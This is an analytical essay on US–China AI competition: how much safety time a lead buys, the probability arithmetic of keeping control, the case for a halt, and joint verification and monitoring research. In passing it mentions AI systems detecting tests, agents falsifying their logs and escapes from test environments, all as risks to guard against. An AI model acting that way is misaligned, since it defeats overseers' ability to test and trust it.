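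The difference arises because a research lead is twice as likely if the relative claim is true as if it is false, but only 1.07 times as likely for the absolute claim. The 75% could be too high, since a country that can't control AI probably has a weak research field. But even at 40%, a research lead would raise the chance of control only from 20% to 33%.

Raising the probability that the country could keep control from 20% to 50% would take evidence four times as likely if it could as if it couldn't. A hard test might provide that evidence, if controllable systems passed 80% of the time and uncontrollable ones 20% of the time. The result would be less informative if systems could detect the test. A few good tests of the actual systems could still outweigh any amount of data on who publishes the most safety research.

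### How much time would a lead buy?

A developer can slow down without losing first place only until it has used up its lead, so the extra time it gains for safety work can't exceed that lead. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and its developers cut their speed by half while China's continue as before. China catches up after 16 months. In that time the Americans have made eight months' worth of progress at their old speed, so they have gained eight months. Slowing down more gently would make the lead last longer, but the total gain would still be eight months.

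Some estimates put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. CAISI's comparisons suggest gaps of about six months for GLM-5.2 and eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows how much of various leads would remain after a complete halt by the leader, if the follower didn't slow down.

| Lead before the halt | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months behind | 8 months behind |
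| 8 months | 2 months ahead | 4 months behind |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | Level |
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 12 months ahead |

Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would use up most of an eight-month lead and exceed a four-month one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He thought "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. To meet both conditions without China's cooperation, the United States would need a lead of at least a year. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible, but only if the government closes gaps in its export controls and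 stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

These calculations assume that the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. If Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models, they will slow down when the Americans do, and the same lead will give the Americans more time. But Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal the parameters of a leading model, which would end the lead overnight.

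Open-weight models are a further problem because nobody can recall them after people have downloaded them. If they are four months behind closed models, then once a closed model becomes able to carry out a new kind of cyberattack, software companies would have about four months to repair the flaws the attack exploits. After that, anyone may be able to download a model that can carry out the same attack and remove its safeguards. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be keeping more of their best models closed, which could lengthen the delay.

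A national lead is also hard to use, because it is divided among competing companies. Suppose one American company is two months ahead of a second, which is six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. The first company can slow down for only two months before its American rival catches up, even though it is eight months ahead of the Chinese developer. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. According to The Indian Express, he admits that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. He also wants outside evaluators to work permanently inside each company, partly so that competitors can trust one another's promises.

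The government may not want to use its lead to slow down either. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) contrasts Amodei's position with that of President Trump, who opposes slowing down because he doesn't want to lose the American advantage. The more a government fears falling behind, the less likely it is to give up any of its lead for safety, however large the lead becomes.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, disputes that time is as short as Anthropic thinks. It mocks the idea that transformative AI is always two years away, and objects to Anthropic's assumption that armies and economies will adopt new AI capabilities almost at once. If adoption takes years, a rival whose models are a few months behind may lose little, and the leader can slow down with less risk. The joke about dates is weaker evidence, because forecasters can be wrong several times and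 then be right, and Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

### Would a larger lead make China cooperate?

McGuire supports his doubts about China by citing the only official dialogue on AI the two governments had held when he wrote, in 2024. In his account, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. One meeting is limited evidence, and McGuire belonged to the US administration that took part. But if he is right, China was more interested in getting chips than in making AI safer.

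The governments have since agreed to a channel for reporting serious incidents, without the much larger lead that McGuire wanted. This doesn't refute his claim that China wouldn't accept meaningful limits on its AI, because the channel doesn't impose any.

McGuire's historical example suggests that cooperation came from fear on both sides rather than from one side's lead. He writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but signed two agreements within nine months of it. The United States already had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union before the crisis, so a large lead hadn't been enough. McGuire doesn't want to wait for an AI disaster to have the same effect, and thinks fear of American AI could take its place.

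China might react to that fear in other ways. Aschenbrenner expects that countries about to lose the race would be strongly tempted to attack the leader's data centres. He would try to prevent this by offering China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept rules against spreading dangerous AI, and in return the United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. China would have to trust that promise even though Aschenbrenner expects the United States to be able to destroy China's nuclear forces.

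Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier treaty would collapse. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat couldn't gain much by building more. But if a few months' lead in AI could decide a war, either side could win by secretly restarting its programme. This is a serious objection to a treaty that limits AI capabilities, but a much weaker one to sharing a method for monitoring agents, since neither side could win a war by abandoning that method.

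Chinese critics see the proposed order of events as a demand that China submit. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times, which accused Amodei of wanting to exclude China from global AI governance and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The newspaper has an obvious interest in discrediting export controls. But the coalition that Amodei proposed in June would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries, and countries could join only if they rejected AI-powered repression. Joining would require China's leaders to change how they govern as well as how they test AI.

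### Two countries have to keep control

Even if the United States could control its own systems, it would still be exposed to China's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States has a 95% chance of keeping control of its advanced AI and China has an 80% chance, and that neither result affects the other. The chance that both keep control is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, which leaves a 24% chance that at least one country fails.

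Perfect American alignment would raise the combined chance only to 80%. Raising China's chance from 80% to 85% would bring it to about 81% (0.95 × 0.85). In this example, the United States would therefore gain slightly more from a five-point improvement in Chinese safety than from perfecting its own.

The two results may not be independent, because developers in both countries use some of the same methods, which could fail in both places at once. This makes little difference here, because with these individual chances, the probability that both keep control must lie between 75% and 80%, however closely the failures are linked. The number of developers matters more. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance, all ten would keep control only 60% of the time.

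The leading country could use its more capable AI to protect itself from other countries' failures, but only if that AI were powerful enough to fight a rogue AI and still obeyed its operators. Amodei wants his coalition to build shared AI defences, including against cyberattacks. If American defences could contain half of all Chinese failures, the chance of avoiding a disaster from either country would rise from 76% to about 86%. To rely on those defences, the United States would need to have already solved alignment for its own strongest models.

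### What if nobody can align superhuman AI?

Some researchers think that no developer, American or Chinese, can control advanced AI yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, a national lead only determines which country causes the disaster. They want an international halt to development.

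Their certainty is unusual, but many people who reject their conclusion accept part of the premise. Aschenbrenner calls reliable control of AI systems much smarter than people an "unsolved technical problem", but he believes researchers can solve it. His case for a lead therefore depends on American developers solving it in the time they gain. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make industry, energy and alliances irrelevant.

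In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter about the possible automation of AI research, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, later put the number above 1,300 and reports that the signatories asked the US government to build the capacity to slow such research through international coordination. The signatories know more than most outsiders about what their companies can do, and they evidently didn't think being ahead was enough protection.

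A halt would also have large drawbacks. It would delay useful applications, the United States would give up much of its advantage, and inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. If alignment turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the world would have accepted these drawbacks for less benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, a country's safety depends more on its developers' conduct than on its rank in safety research.

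### What could rivals work on together?

Countries that distrust each other can still share some kinds of safety research. Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of joint work on four risks: the work could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to cause harm.

| Area | Example of joint work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or one side builds in a way to cheat |
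| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and who must hear about it | A country writes the rules to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Running a shared computing centre for safety experiments | A partner uses the computers to build more capable or harmful AI |
| Evaluations | Testing whether models give false or biased answers | Tests of more dangerous abilities reveal secrets or ways to make models perform better |

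"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" suggests that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas for rivals to work on together. Verification means checking a claim that a developer has made. For example, an inspector might confirm that a model was trained on a particular dataset without learning everything else about the model. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, similarly limited what inspectors could see by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution.

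One side could try to hide a flaw in a jointly built verification system and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying people who find flaws in it. The two sides would also have more reason to trust a system they had built together. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for measuring each other's nuclear tests, which helped their governments reach arms control agreements.

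McGuire argues that nobody could verify an AI agreement with China today, and the technical evidence mostly supports him. Bucknall and colleagues wrote that methods for verifying the use of computing power were at an early stage and that methods for proving a language model will behave as intended were inadequate. But weak verification is a better argument against signing a strict treaty now than against studying verification together, because McGuire's objection will be just as strong in five years if nobody does the research.

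Agreeing on protocols would be quicker, because both sides would mostly be writing down what they already know. The incident channel would be more useful if both governments agreed on which events they had to report. Otherwise China might report only attacks on other organisations while the United States also reported escapes from test environments, and each could accuse the other of hiding something. Neither government would have to reveal how its best models worked.

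Bucknall and colleagues compared the dangers of cooperation but didn't try to measure its benefits, so the safest subjects to share may not be the most useful. A common definition of an incident, for example, wouldn't help anyone align a model. Joint research on testing the systems that monitor AI agents would be more relevant to control. Bucknall and colleagues thought this wouldn't carry the same risks as testing models directly, where researchers often have to find the instructions that make a model perform at its best. Some developers have since made one such instruction, "think step by step", part of how they run their products.

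Large joint projects can also be slow. ITER, the fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together, was nine years behind schedule when Bucknall and colleagues wrote their paper. A shared computing centre delayed that long would come too late for a risk that Amodei expects within a year or two. Smaller projects, such as a public set of tests for monitoring software, could start with a few university groups.

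Suppose, in the earlier example with invented numbers, that sharing safety methods raised China's chance of keeping control from 80% to 90% but also helped Chinese developers catch up, which made American developers hurry and take more risks. The American chance could fall from 95% to about 84% before the chance of both countries keeping control dropped below the original 76%. This calculation covers only loss of control, however. McGuire's main worry is that China would deliberately use its AI for cyberattacks and military operations, and better alignment could make the AI more reliable for those uses too.

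Sharing therefore makes most sense for methods that make accidents less likely and add little to what a model can do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would be a poor candidate, because it also made chatbots much more useful. A way to detect when an agent is falsifying its logs would be better, although a developer could also use it to make agents reliable enough to sell.

Some policy proposals support both a national lead and international cooperation. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports extending the American lead, to gain time and bargaining power, but also calls for faster work on verification between countries that don't trust each other. IFP wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. It also recommends that national AI institutes work together on the technical means of verification.

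Extending the American lead and talking to China about safety could interfere with each other. The United States extends its lead mainly by restricting chips, and China's diplomats came to complain about those restrictions in 2024. McGuire would keep the restrictions out of the talks. If China refuses to discuss safety on those terms, the United States will have to decide whether a few more months of lead are worth more than a safer rival.
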